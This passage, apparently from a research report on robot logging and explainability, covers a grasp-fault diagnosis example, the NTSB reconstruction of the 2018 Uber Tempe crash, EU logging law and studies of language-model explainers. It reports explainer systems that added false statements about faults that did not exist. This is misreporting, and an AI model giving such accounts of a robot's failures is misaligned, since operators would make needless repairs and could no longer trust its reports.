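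Engineers can also keep some records longer than others. Joint data from the minute before a failed grasp may be enough to find a sagging shoulder, but tracing the cup's position may require records from three days earlier, when the robot stored it. The upper levels produce few entries, so the robot can keep them for months.

### Clocks that disagree

The camera and the arm often run on separate computers, each with its own clock. If the clocks differ by 20 ms while the hand moves at 0.5 m/s, an engineer who matches their records by timestamp will misplace the hand by 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01 m, or 1 cm. At the same speed, an offset of 120 ms would make a perfectly accurate arm appear 6 cm out of place.

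This error disappears when the hand is still, so the safest comparison uses images taken after it has stopped. For faster events, the log must include the measured offset between the clocks. If nobody recorded it, an engineer can estimate it from an event that appears in both records. When the hand bumps into the rack, for example, the camera shows the contact and the joint torques jump.

Identifiers preserve the order of cause and effect even if the clocks are wrong. A target numbered 7.2.1 came after the planner issued step 7.2, regardless of their timestamps.

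### Finding the fault in the cup example

Suppose the cup hangs 100 cm above the floor and the hand closes at 94 cm. The table shows the relevant log entries for each of the four possible causes, with heights in centimetres.

| Log entry | Stored position out of date | Reach cut short | Policy aims too low | Shoulder sags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner: cup's height | 94 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Skill or policy: height at the end of the planned path | 94 | 100 | 94 | 100 |
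| Sequencer: how the reach ended | Finished | Timed out | Finished | Finished |
| Controller: target height when the fingers closed | 94 | 94 | 94 | 100 |
| Controller: measured height at that moment | 94 | 94 | 94 | 94 |
| Camera: cup's height | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The controller's entries are identical for three of the four causes. From the joint log alone, an engineer could recognise only the sagging shoulder.

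If the planner's entry is missing and another program has since corrected the database, an engineer would probably blame the policy for an error caused by an out-of-date position, and might retrain it unnecessarily.

When the policy is at fault, its version number can help explain why. If version 12 ended its reaches at 100 cm and version 13 ends them at 94 cm for the same cup, the retraining between them is the likely cause. Earlier successful grasps are also the best comparison when the policy has learned to compensate for a sagging arm.

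With a bent bracket, both of the controller's entries would be 100, and only the camera would show the hand at 94.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an automated test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat of the car, a modified Volvo. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's records. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes this sequence:

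| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the software classified her as | Path it predicted for her | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None | Drove on |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary | Drove on |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary | Drove on |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | Drove on |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary and along the left lane, alternating | Drove on |
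| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | Drove on |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | Drove on |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Held back emergency braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounded an alert and started a plan to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | | Operator took the steering wheel |

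The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a typical goal for its class. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the typical goal was to continue along that lane. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's positions from before the change. It therefore kept losing the evidence that the woman was crossing the road, and did not predict that her path would enter the car's lane until 1.2 seconds before impact.

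At that point, an emergency rule applied. Uber was concerned about false alarms, so the software held back braking for 1 second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It didn't alert the operator when this second began. Once the second had passed, it would brake hard only if it could avoid the collision without exceeding a deceleration of 7 m/s² or a limit on how quickly the braking could build up. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually.

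Stopping from 43.2 mph at 7 m/s² takes about 27 m, even if the brakes produce that deceleration immediately. The car was about 22 m from the point of impact when the software detected the emergency.

The car slowed from 44.6 to 43.8 mph before the software recognised any emergency. The recorded plan shows that it was slowing for a right turn at the next junction. If the recorder had stored only speed and braking, the investigators could have mistaken this for an early reaction to the pedestrian.

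The log contained no reports of sensor or system failures. The radar and lidar (a laser-based distance sensor) had detected the woman in time, but the software's rules for predicting paths and handling emergencies kept the car from responding adequately. Investigators needed those rules as well as the logged classifications to explain what the car did. They also identified the installed software version, which Uber's other cars of this model were using. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when this can only soften the impact.

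Uber supplied the data from its driving software, so an independent record was valuable. Volvo's control modules had stored between 8 and 15 seconds of data around the impact, and the NTSB found that the speeds and other motion data agreed with Uber's. Volvo's driver-assistance recorder contained nothing about the car's automatic braking system, because Uber's software had switched that system off. Volvo therefore simulated what the system would have done, assuming ideal sensors. The simulated car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

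An inward-facing camera recorded the operator. About 6 seconds before impact, she looked down towards where she had put her phone, and she looked up again about 1 second before impact. The NTSB gave her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and ineffective oversight of operators among the contributing factors.

Because of a slight communication delay, investigators couldn't tell whether the car had begun its gradual slowdown before the operator took control.

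### An ethical black box for robots

Few robots carry as many recording devices as that test car. Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed in 2017 that robots should have an ethical black box, like an aircraft's flight data recorder. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) supports the idea but notes that researchers still had to work out what data to record, how often and over what period, and how to protect privacy.

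*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) proposes a draft standard for data recorders in robots that interact with people. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect the robot's operation. When storage is full, new records replace the oldest. Each record has a checksum for detecting altered data and timestamps from both the robot's clock and the recorder's. The format has fields for the commanded and actual position of each motor, sensor values, camera images, user commands, and a decision code with a reason.

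In one sample record, a wheeled robot is turning left, and the reason given is "obstacle detected". Six of its eight infrared sensors read 0.05, while the other two read 0.23 and 0.15. An investigator can compare the stated reason with the sensor values in the same record.

However, the decision field in the draft is optional, as are the motor and sensor fields, so a robot could comply without recording any decisions. The suggested default is one record every 2 seconds for motor movements and short-range sensors, and one every 10 seconds for images. In Tempe, the car held back its braking for 1 second, which could have fallen entirely between two such records. Recording every decision when it happens would avoid this.

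Investigators also need practice with these records. In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) staged an accident with a robot worn on a volunteer's upper body. Other volunteers acted as investigators, interviewing the witnesses and considering their testimony alongside the box's data.

IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, also covers people who never read logs. It has separate scales for users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators and legal experts, each running from 0 (no transparency) to 5. On the users' scale:

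- Level 1 requires documentation that users can understand.
- Level 2 requires interactive training material.
- Level 3 requires the robot to explain its latest action on request.
- Level 4 requires it to answer what it would do in a given situation.
- Level 5 requires continuous explanations that adapt to the user.

Separate scales suit robots because their records are more useful to some people than to others. For example, a robot with detailed logs but only a printed manual could score well for investigators and poorly for users.

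### What EU law requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, sets recording requirements for many robots. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article by EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks.

All machinery within its scope must be able to keep a log of interventions and of the safety software versions uploaded after the machine goes on the market or into service. The log must cover five years from each upload. The machine must also be able to identify, at any time, the software it needs to operate safely.

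Machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" and some autonomy must also record data on the decisions of software-based safety systems and keep it for one year. The regulation's definitions don't make clear whether a network whose weights stay fixed after training counts as self-evolving. Both records serve only to show a national authority, on a reasoned request, that the machine complies, so these rules alone don't give an injured worker access to the data.

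The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets broader logging duties for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires these systems to allow automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed which robots these duties apply to. It entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where the technical duties for high-risk products don't apply directly. The European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP notes that the practical effect will depend on their content.

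| Robot | Recording duties |
|---|---|
| Factory arm or warehouse robot | Machinery Regulation from 20 January 2027, with AI requirements to follow |
| Toy or medical robot with high-risk AI | AI Act from 2 August 2028 |
| Robot with AI for a listed high-risk use, such as emotion recognition | AI Act from 2 December 2027 |
| Self-driving car approved under EU vehicle law | Outside the Machinery Regulation |
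| Robot built for temporary laboratory research, or for military or police use | Outside the Machinery Regulation |

Taylor Wessing's *The EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the political agreement, gives toys and medical devices as examples of products that remain under the AI Act's high-risk rules. The Machinery Regulation also excludes many household appliances, so it would probably cover a robot that fetches cups in an office but might not cover a similar one for the home.

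Even for the office robot, the one-year rule covers only systems with a safety function, meaning a protective measure against a risk. If the rule applies, the manufacturer must ensure that the robot records the decisions of a program that stops the arm when a person comes close. But the planner's choice of hook and the policy's reach for the cup are not protective measures, so the rule doesn't require the log entries that would show why the hand closed 6 cm too low.

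## Can a robot explain its failures accurately, and do the explanations help people?

A robot can explain many of its failures accurately if separate programs explain separate parts of its control system and each question reaches the right program. In a 2026 test on a home robot, such a system gave the correct cause and said nothing false in 93% of cases. The evidence that explanations help people is weaker. People often feel better informed and can sometimes describe the robot more accurately, but a small study found no improvement in their predictions of its next action.

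### Questions that don't name a module

Love, Gebellí and colleagues (2026) point out in *HEXAR* that most methods for explaining robots cover a single module, such as navigation or motion planning, while users ask about the whole task. A module is a piece of software with one function, and a level of the control system may contain several. For example, someone waiting for a cup asks "why didn't you bring it?" They usually don't know that the robot computes a position estimate, so they don't ask why the estimate was wrong.

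The cause of the hand closing 6 cm below the cup could be in the records of any level. The contrastive methods for plans can explain a miss caused by an outdated cup position, but not one caused by a sagging shoulder. Watching the robot doesn't reliably reveal the cause either. Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson report in *Robot transparency* that designers, like untrained users, have difficulty working out their own robots' behaviour by observation.

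An explanation system has to find the level of the control system that caused the failure before it writes an explanation. Language models write so fluently that a person may not notice when the system has failed to find the cause.

### Giving all the records to one language model

The simplest design gives one language model the user's question and everything the robot recorded. Love and colleagues describe several such systems, including one that collects all the logs of a robot running ROS 2 and answers questions from them. Its designers present it as suitable for any ROS 2 robot but tested it only on navigation.

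REFLECT (2023) first summarizes events from the robot's plan, sound recordings, and a scene graph, which lists objects and their relations, such as "cup on upper hook". It then checks whether the robot achieved each subgoal. If the robot missed one, REFLECT prompts a language model to look for an error in the execution, and otherwise to look for an error in the plan.

This division could lead to a wrong diagnosis in the cup task. The subgoal "cup in hand" fails, so the model looks for an execution error, even if the arm correctly carried out a plan based on an outdated position. The scene graph might still show that the position was outdated if it places the cup on the other hook.

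RONAR uses similar inputs, plus the state of the robot's joints and base. It produces a running narration, which it then uses to explain failures. RACCOON selects the relevant modules before passing their information to the language model, which shortens the model's input, but the same model still explains every module.

These systems are known to handle long inputs poorly, so some methods search the logs for relevant entries, as Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues (2026) note in *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models*. They also warn that language models often lack information about the robot's internal state and can produce fluent text that the records don't support.

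### Explanations from behaviour trees and ontologies

A behaviour tree already contains reasons that a program can turn into sentences. Han and colleagues rearranged trees into a goal, subgoals, steps and single actions, then used these to fill in sentence templates. For the cup tree, a template might produce "I stopped because 'Cup in hand?' failed after 'Grasp cup'". LeMasurier and colleagues gave the same structure to a language model, which can answer a wider range of questions. Love and others used causal and counterfactual explanations to answer questions of the form "why this and not that?"

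The accuracy of the explanations depends on what the tree checks. Without the "Cup in hand?" check, the robot that comes back with an empty hand would report that it had completed the task. The whole-robot version of the method also assumes that one tree contains all the robot's decisions, which is false for a robot whose grasping skill is a neural network.

An ontology is a formal description of the kinds of things in a domain and the relations between them, with rules for drawing conclusions. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues used one to compare runs of a laboratory copy of an industrial job in which a person and a robot inspect the cases of solid-state drives. Their software calculates the number of tasks in each run, the total time, and a penalty that reflects how much the person had to intervene.

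The software calls a value typical if it lies in the shortest interval that contains a chosen percentage of the recorded values. Suppose ten cup deliveries took 44, 45, 45, 46, 46, 47, 47, 48, 60 and 75 seconds, and the percentage is 80%. The shortest interval containing eight of the values runs from 44 to 48 seconds, so the 60-second and 75-second deliveries are atypical. A run counts as typical only if all its properties are typical. The software uses these facts to write a comparison of two runs, and a language model shortens it.

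The shortened texts were easier to read than the originals and stayed close to them in meaning, according to automatic scores for length, readability and semantic similarity. But the similarity score may not drop much if the model swaps "shorter" for "longer", which would reverse the explanation. The comparison can also show that one delivery took 15 seconds longer than another, but not what delayed the robot. And if a fault slows most deliveries, slow deliveries will look typical.

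### One explainer for each module

HEXAR replaces the single language model with several component explainers, each of which explains one module from that module's own records. An explainer selector receives the user's question and chooses among them. Engineers can add HEXAR to an existing robot without changing its modules, because the explainers only read messages and logs that the robot already produces. For the same reason, they can't explain anything the robot doesn't record.

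Love and colleagues built a version for TIAGo, a wheeled robot that fetched objects, carried messages and talked to people in a studio apartment. It had a task planner and four skills:

| Module | What its explainer uses | How it produces an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Task planner | The request, the plan, errors in turning the plan into skills, and the status of each skill | A language model answers the question |
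| Navigation | Logs from the navigation software, without the repetitive entries | A language model answers, with examples of the faults that such logs can reveal |
| Asking a person for help | A causal model of what happened during the skill | A program finds a change that would have led to success |
| Speaking | Whether the skill ran out of time | A fixed sentence |
| Recommending a pizza | The available ingredients | LIME, a general method that ranks the inputs by their influence on a decision |

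The help skill, the most complicated one, is a state machine that finds a person, approaches them, asks for help and waits for them to confirm that they have finished. Its explanations give a condition and an alternative, such as "I didn't ask because the nearest person was 6 m away. I would have asked someone within 3 m."

The selector first looks up the robot's latest plan. If the plan was invalid, it chooses the planner's explainer, and if a skill failed, it chooses that skill's explainer. If it finds neither, a language model chooses an explainer based on the wording of the question. The selector also passes on the task, the time window and the status of each skill, so the explainer can examine the relevant part of the log. HEXAR's general design allows several explainers to answer together, but this version always chooses one.

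### Twenty situations with known causes

The team tested the system on 20 situations. Four concerned planning, six navigation, eight asking for help, one speaking and one the pizza recommendation. In one, the robot was plugged into its charger, which disabled navigation. In another, somebody agreed to help but never confirmed they had finished. Two of the 20 involved no fault, because people also ask about normal behaviour. The researchers produced the situations by changing settings, placing obstacles and inserting faulty plans, so they knew the correct explanation each time.

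The researchers ran each situation with three different instructions and recorded the 60 runs. For every run they asked three questions, ranging from "What happened?" to more specific ones such as "Why did it take you so long?" This gave 180 explanations from each of three systems, HEXAR and two alternatives. The first alternative passed all the same information to a single language model. The second ran all five explainers, then told a language model to merge their answers and keep only what was relevant. All three systems used Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model that runs on an ordinary graphics card.

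| | HEXAR | One language model | All explainers combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the root cause | 97% | 73% | 92% |
| Included a false statement | 7% | 28% | 32% |
| Found the root cause and included nothing false | 93% | 66% | 67% |
| Average run time | 1.73 s | 7.86 s | 10.05 s |

The combined system found nearly as many causes as HEXAR but added false statements to almost a third of its explanations. When the robot was plugged into its charger, HEXAR gave that as the reason it couldn't navigate. The combined system gave the same reason, then incorrectly added that the plan was wrong because it skipped the kitchen, where the coffee was. A user who believed both statements would unplug the robot and then try to correct a plan that was fine.

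Love and colleagues trace most of the combined system's errors to the planner's explainer, which reported problems that did not exist. A question like "why didn't you bring it?" implies that something went wrong, and an explainer with access only to the plan may find a fault there. The model that merged the answers then had to separate real faults from false ones without access to the evidence behind them.

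The single model's main weakness was missing the cause. It did about as well as HEXAR on planning and navigation, where HEXAR's explainers are also language models, and on the two simple skills. It did much worse on asking for help, where HEXAR uses the causal model. Eight of the 20 situations involved asking for help, so the gap of 24 percentage points in causes found depends heavily on which situations were chosen. On a robot with simpler skills, separate explainers might improve accuracy much less, though they would probably still save time.

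### When the cause is in a different module

HEXAR's selector chose the right explainer in 179 of 180 cases. In the remaining case, the planner had left out the step of driving to the living room to deliver a book. The selector detected no failed skill or invalid plan, so the language model had to rely on the user's question, "Why didn't you go to the living room?", and wrongly chose the navigation explainer. The robot replied that it didn't have enough information to answer. This didn't help the user, but a made-up reason would have been worse.

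A similar problem could arise with the cup, even when the selector follows its rules correctly. Suppose the stored position is 6 cm too low. The plan is valid, the grasp skill returns "closed empty", and the selector chooses the grasp explainer because that skill failed. The grasp records show that the hand reached the height it was sent to and found nothing. An explanation based on these records would be accurate but incomplete, and it would direct the operator to the gripper when the error is in the planner's stored position. If the grasp skill returned success because the fingers had closed, the selector would detect no failure and would have to rely on the wording of the question.

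HEXAR's design offers a remedy, because one explainer can call another. The grasp explainer could pass the question to the planner's explainer, which would look up when the robot last measured the cup's position. Love and colleagues acknowledge that their explainers depended little on one another, so the test provides little evidence about faults that pass through several levels.

The 93% also comes from one robot in one apartment, with faults the researchers had thought of in advance. Each situation supplied nine explanations, so the 180 results are not independent. No users took part, and three of the co-authors judged the explanations separately, without knowing which system had produced each one. They disagreed on only about 1% of judgements, which suggests the criteria were clear, but outside judges might apply them differently.

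None of the modules was a vision-language-action model (VLA) either. An explainer for a learned grasp would have to rely on something like the named features of the MIND monitor, which usually did not identify the right type of failure.

### Whether people can describe what the robot is doing

An accurate explanation may not help the person who receives it. Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017), in *Improving Robot Transparency*, tested a simple live display of a robot's current priorities. Their robot, R5, is a small tracked vehicle that searches an area for people. It has six "drives", or prioritized goals, such as roaming, avoiding obstacles, detecting humans and protecting its motors. The display shows the drives as boxes and highlights the active ones.

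Forty-five people watched a five-minute video of R5 moving around a pen with a researcher. About half of them also saw the display. Afterwards they answered questions, such as what the robot's task was, in their own words. A researcher who didn't know which video each person had seen scored the answers from 0 to 6.

| | Video only | Video with display |
|---|---|---|
| Reported understanding the robot's objective | 68% | 74% |
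| Average accuracy score, out of 6 | 1.86 | 3.39 |
| Believed the robot was thinking | 36% | 65% |

Without the display, two-thirds of the viewers believed they understood the robot's objective, yet the group earned only 31% of the available points on the scored questions. Some of their theories were very wrong, and many gave the robot far more complex aims than it had. The display raised the score to 57% but barely changed how many people claimed to understand. The questions covered more than the objective, so the two measures aren't directly comparable. Even so, researchers who had only asked people whether they understood would have missed most of the display's benefit.

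In a second experiment, 55 adult visitors to a science centre in Bristol watched the robot itself for at least three minutes. The researchers switched the display on for some periods and off for others. As in the first experiment, visitors who saw the display gave more accurate answers.

Part of the gain probably came from labels such as "Detect Human", which nearly answer a question about the robot's task. The display is still useful to a passer-by, who needs that information. But an operator with a failed grasp needs to know why a skill went wrong, and the test didn't cover failures of that kind.

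### Whether knowledge of the design helps people use the robot

Hindemith, Vollmer and colleagues (2020), in *Why robots should be technical*, argue that a user's faulty idea of how a robot works is one of the main sources of confusion. They studied whether teaching people technical concepts would correct that idea. Only about a third of their participants could detect errors that resulted from the way a state machine works. This suggests that an operator may not be able to follow a state machine even if its diagram is small.

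In *Improving HRI Through Robot Architecture Transparency*, Hindemith, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2021) then designed a simpler control system for untrained users. Each behaviour has an action, preconditions, and sometimes other behaviours that must finish first. Preconditions refer to readable facts such as "person visible", and only one behaviour runs at a time.

In an online test, 81 people had 30 minutes to teach a simulated robot three regions of an apartment. Participants moved a figure around the apartment for the robot to follow, and typed commands such as the name of a region. Everyone first watched a video of about eight minutes on how the robot worked, and also saw a diagram of its behaviours. One group got nothing more. For a second group, the diagram also changed live to show which preconditions held and which behaviour was running. A third group built the behaviours themselves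 beforehand, by following a tutorial in a visual editor. A fourth group had both the live diagram and the tutorial.

| Group | People | Correct answers about behaviours | Taught all three regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagram only | 20 | 35% | 65% |
| Live display | 21 | 45% | 81% |
| Visual editor | 20 | 70% | 60% |
| Both | 20 | 58% | 60% |

Each question had three possible answers, so guessing would give about 33%. People who had only the diagram therefore knew almost nothing about what a behaviour was, even after the video. The two groups that used the editor knew significantly more about the system as a whole, especially about behaviours. The live display had no measurable effect on knowledge. The paper describes the overall difference between the first and last groups as significant, although the p-value of 0.058 is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

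Participants who completed the task knew more about the design than those who didn't, but this doesn't establish Hindemith and colleagues' conclusion that such knowledge improves the interaction. They tested people's knowledge after the task, so the successful participants may have learned more because the robot had done what they wanted. The editor groups also knew more but didn't succeed more often, partly because some members took too long over the tutorial or never finished it. These groups included 14 of the 18 people who failed to teach even a single region.

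The live display group had the highest success rate, with 17 of 21 people succeeding, compared with 13 of 20 in the group that had only the diagram. Groups this small could easily differ that much by chance. Hindemith and colleagues suspect that the display taught people something that their questionnaire didn't measure.

R5's display had a much clearer effect, possibly because the tests differed. R5's observers only had to watch and describe what was in front of them, and had received no introduction. Hindemith's participants were busy operating the robot, and the questions were about general concepts such as preconditions. For an operator in the middle of a task, a display may be most useful for making the next decision, even if they can't answer questions about it later.

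### Whether people can predict the next action

Predicting what the robot will do is a harder test, and it matters most to an operator who has to decide whether to intervene. *HiBRIDGE* (Nigro, Gunes and colleagues, 2026) included this test in a study of a robot that talks with groups. A network decides whom the robot will address and what kind of remark it will make. The hierarchical version decides in stages: whether to address one person or everyone, whether to start something new or respond, and then which kind of remark to make. The flat version makes all these choices at once.

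The researchers trained decision trees to imitate both versions and turned the path through each tree into a text explanation. Like any surrogate model, these trees may misrepresent the network.

Twenty people watched short clips of the robot in conversation and carried out three tasks. When they rated explanations one at a time, the hierarchical ones scored 3.59 on a standard satisfaction scale and the flat ones 3.34, a difference that was not statistically significant. The paper's abstract describes the hierarchical explanations as "more helpful", but its overall ratings don't support this. When people saw both explanations of the same clip side by side, they clearly preferred the hierarchical one, choosing it 45 times and the flat one 23 times. They judged both equally good 7 times and rejected both 5 times.

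In the prediction task, the clip stopped just before the robot spoke. Participants read an explanation with the decision blanked out, then guessed whom the robot would address and how. For other clips, they guessed without an explanation. Their accuracy was about the same with hierarchical explanations, flat explanations and no explanation.

Nigro and colleagues suggest that the task itself was difficult, because several remarks are often reasonable at the same point in a conversation. Their best network matched the recorded robot's choice only 64% of the time on conversations of this type. Each participant also saw only two clips with each kind of explanation, so the study could have missed a moderate improvement.

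The researchers also had 12 people, in pairs, talk to both versions of the robot for about three minutes each. The hierarchical version had higher average ratings on all six questions, including 4.00 against 3.33 for usefulness, but none of the differences was significant. These ratings concern the conversation, so they add little evidence about the explanations.

### Feeling informed

People consistently report that they like to see a robot's steps. In *SHRIMP* (2026), participants gave a household robot tasks such as setting a table and preparing a snack. They rated the robot as significantly more transparent when they could see and edit its planned steps than when they couldn't see the plan. Nineteen said that seeing the steps helped them understand the plan. Because they could also edit the steps, the ratings may partly reflect the extra control.

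Some participants described a more practical benefit. They compared the displayed steps with what they had meant to ask for, found the differences, and used the steps to word a better instruction. An operator who sees a wrong step, such as "take the cup from the lower hook", before the robot sets off can correct it immediately, without needing to understand how the planner works.

*Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (2024) offers a questionnaire for measuring how transparent people find a robot. It covers legibility, explainability and predictability separately, with statements such as "The robot's overall functioning is a mystery to me". One finding was that making a robot more predictable also changes other impressions of it, so researchers can't assume that a design feature affects only the impression it was meant to improve.

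The questionnaire measures how well people think they understand, which can be far from what they know. Hindemith's editor groups, for example, learned the most about the robot but gave the system lower usability ratings than the other participants did. A company that chose its interface by customer ratings would have dropped the editor, even though it was the only one of the two aids that measurably taught people anything.

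### Misplaced confidence and misplaced trust

Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson describe trust as calibrated when people rely on a system within its capabilities and know its limits. An explanation can make trust too low, so that an operator gives up on a robot that is about to succeed, or too high, so that the operator accepts a wrong account because it sounds reasonable. In *Robot transparency, trust and utility*, Wortham and Theodorou reviewed the literature on how transparency affects trust and usefulness, and found the relationship complex, particularly outside industry.

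The closest evidence of misplaced confidence is in Wortham's 2018 doctoral thesis, *Using Other Minds*. He had a robot speak about its internal state instead of showing it on a screen. This made observers' descriptions more accurate, as the display had. Many more people watching on video also claimed to understand the robot. But average accuracy never rose above 59% in any of his experiments. Wortham suggests that talking robots might deceive people more easily than silent ones.

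People found the robot more intelligent and more likeable when it had a simple bee-like cover, although it behaved almost identically without one. They also looked at the covered robot more closely and described it more accurately, but the cover drew their attention away from the display, so the display helped them less.

Hindemith and colleagues found a similar pattern in their simulation. Participants who saw the robot as more humanlike rated the system as more usable but were less likely to complete the task. The lower completion rate is uncertain because the paper gives two different p-values for it, 0.0158 and 0.0518. People also rated the robot after the task, so it isn't clear whether the impression or the failure came first. But the logs show how such an impression can lead to errors. Many who failed treated the robot's text window as a chatbot that would answer anything, and never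 gave the commands it could process. A robot that explains itself in fluent conversation may encourage the same mistake.

None of these studies measured trust by what people did when an explanation was wrong. A researcher could do so by giving operators 100 failed grasps with explanations, 80 correct and 20 false, and asking whether they would carry out each suggested repair. An operator who accepts 78 of the correct explanations and 5 of the false ones has learned when to rely on the system. One who accepts all 100 might rate the explanations just as highly, but would make 20 unnecessary repairs. For example, they might replace the finger pads because the robot reported that the cup had slipped, when the hand had never touched the cup.

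## Does keeping the levels understandable make the robot less capable?

Keeping the levels understandable doesn't seem to make robots less capable at tasks with several steps. In most published comparisons, robots with a separate, readable upper level succeed more often than robots run by a single network, although several of these comparisons give one side more data or an extra model. There is much less evidence for whole-body movement, where the case for merging the levels is strongest.

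### The case for merging levels

Figure bases its case on the mechanics of a humanoid body, in which lifting something changes the robot's balance and stepping forward changes its reach. Engineers have usually built one controller for walking and another for handling objects, with a state machine that makes the robot walk, stop, steady itself, reach, grasp and walk again. Figure calls these handoffs slow, brittle and unnatural. In its dishwasher demonstration, the robot closed a drawer with its hip and lifted the dishwasher door with its foot because its hands were full. Either movement would be hard to assign to just one of the two controllers.

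The demonstration doesn't show that the merged design works better. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* notes that Figure didn't report how many attempts the footage took, and that the dishes were plastic. Helix 02 still has three levels that run at different speeds. Figure merged walking with handling, which is different from merging planning with motor control.

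A more general argument concerns the message between levels. Suppose the planner sends "take the cup from the upper hook" whether the cup's handle points left or right, and each direction needs a different grasp. If both are equally common, a lower level that receives only this sentence can't succeed more than half the time, however long it trains. In general, if o is everything the sensors measured and m(o) is the message computed from it:

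best possible success using m(o) ≤ best possible success using o

*Evolve Vision-Language-Action Model into an Agent with On-the-fly Tool-use* (2026) similarly objects that the handcrafted functions in modular systems oversimplify the step from language to action. Chen and colleagues agree that ordinary task descriptions limit how much a VLM can steer a robot, but they addressed this by adding more kinds of readable commands.

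The inequality compares the best possible policies, but training on limited data may produce a better policy from a short message than from raw images. The loss is also smaller when the lower level has its own camera, because that camera's images show the handle.

*Being-M0.7* (2026) gives an idea of the loss on a humanoid robot. Its full version passes a learned prediction to the part that generates motion. When the researchers replaced this prediction with features of the written instruction, success fell from 128 to 105 of 180 trials. Most of the drop came from one task, where success fell from 28 to 8 of 30. Across the other five tasks, the full version succeeded in 100 of 150 trials and the language version in 97. On one of those five, the language version did much better, with 21 successes in 30 trials against 9.

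### The case for keeping them apart

Separate levels let engineers locate faults, replace or test one part at a time, and write down what they already know so that no network has to learn it. *TiPToP* (Shen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built around these advantages. One module locates the objects, estimates their shapes and turns the instruction into a goal such as "crackers on tray". A planner then searches for a sequence of steps and collision-free motions, and a controller carries them out. The system needs no robot training data.

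In 173 trials, the team traced each of the 55 failures to a module. Grasping caused 31, inaccurate object shapes 13, the VLM 6 and the planner 5. Adding a skill for wiping a whiteboard took less than a day and left the existing perception and execution infrastructure unchanged. Moving the system to a different arm took a few hours.

Replacing a part doesn't always help. *PLanAR* (2026) tested a robot system that divided its modules among three VLMs based on how well each VLM did the modules' jobs. This combination did not consistently beat using one strong VLM throughout. In a kitchen, for example, the VLM chosen to detect objects confused the middle drawer with the top one.

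*Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of VLAs on a UR5 arm, accepts that modular systems are easier to interpret but argues that they usually handle only predefined tasks and need extensive engineering for new ones. TiPToP partly fits this description. It couldn't yet open or close things when Shen and colleagues tested it, but adding a skill to it is quick.

### Finding objects in real homes

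An influential early study, *Navigating to Objects in the Real World* (Gervet, Chintala and colleagues, 2022), compared methods for guiding a wheeled robot to a chair, couch, potted plant, toilet, television or bed in six unfamiliar homes. Each method had 60 attempts, and the robot had to stop within 1 metre of the object.

| Method | Simulation | Real homes |
|---|---|---|
| Build a map and explore the nearest unknown area | 78% | 80% |
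| Build a map and let a network choose where to search | 81% | 90% |
| One network from camera images to movements | 77% | 23% |

The last row combines two versions of the single network. The version that scored 77% in simulation failed all ten attempts in a trial home. The team therefore used another version, which had scored 48% in simulation, for the six homes. Its score fell by 25 points there, less than half the drop implied by the table.

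Gervet and colleagues attribute the drop to the difference between simulated and real images. In the modular system, the network that chose where to search received only an overhead map, divided into 5 cm squares with labels such as "couch" or "obstacle". Such a map looks much the same in simulation and in reality. It leaves out most of the image, and here the missing detail would have misled the network, although critics of hand-made interfaces object to such losses. The team also traced five of the modular system's six real-world failures to the depth sensor, which can give wrong readings for mirrors and television screens.

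Networks trained in simulation now do much better on real robots. *FLaRe* (2024) reports a 94.4% success rate for finding objects with a similar robot in an apartment not used in training. Two other learned policies reached 83.3% and 50.0%. The test covered only one apartment and included no modular system, so it doesn't show which approach is better today.

Robot arms have made similar progress. In *MolmoB0T* (2026), a policy trained in simulation put objects into trays and boxes in 90% of 30 attempts in a workroom and 87% in a bedroom. A version of π0.5 trained on real demonstrations succeeded in 27% and 10%. Still, every policy in *SO-101 Bench* (2026) did 9 to 31 percentage points better in simulation than in reality, partly because the real plastic bin was lighter and easier to knock out of place. Gervet and colleagues' result therefore remains good evidence about the networks of 2022,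 but it no longer supports a general claim that single networks fail outside simulation.

### HiRT and the value of a fast lower level

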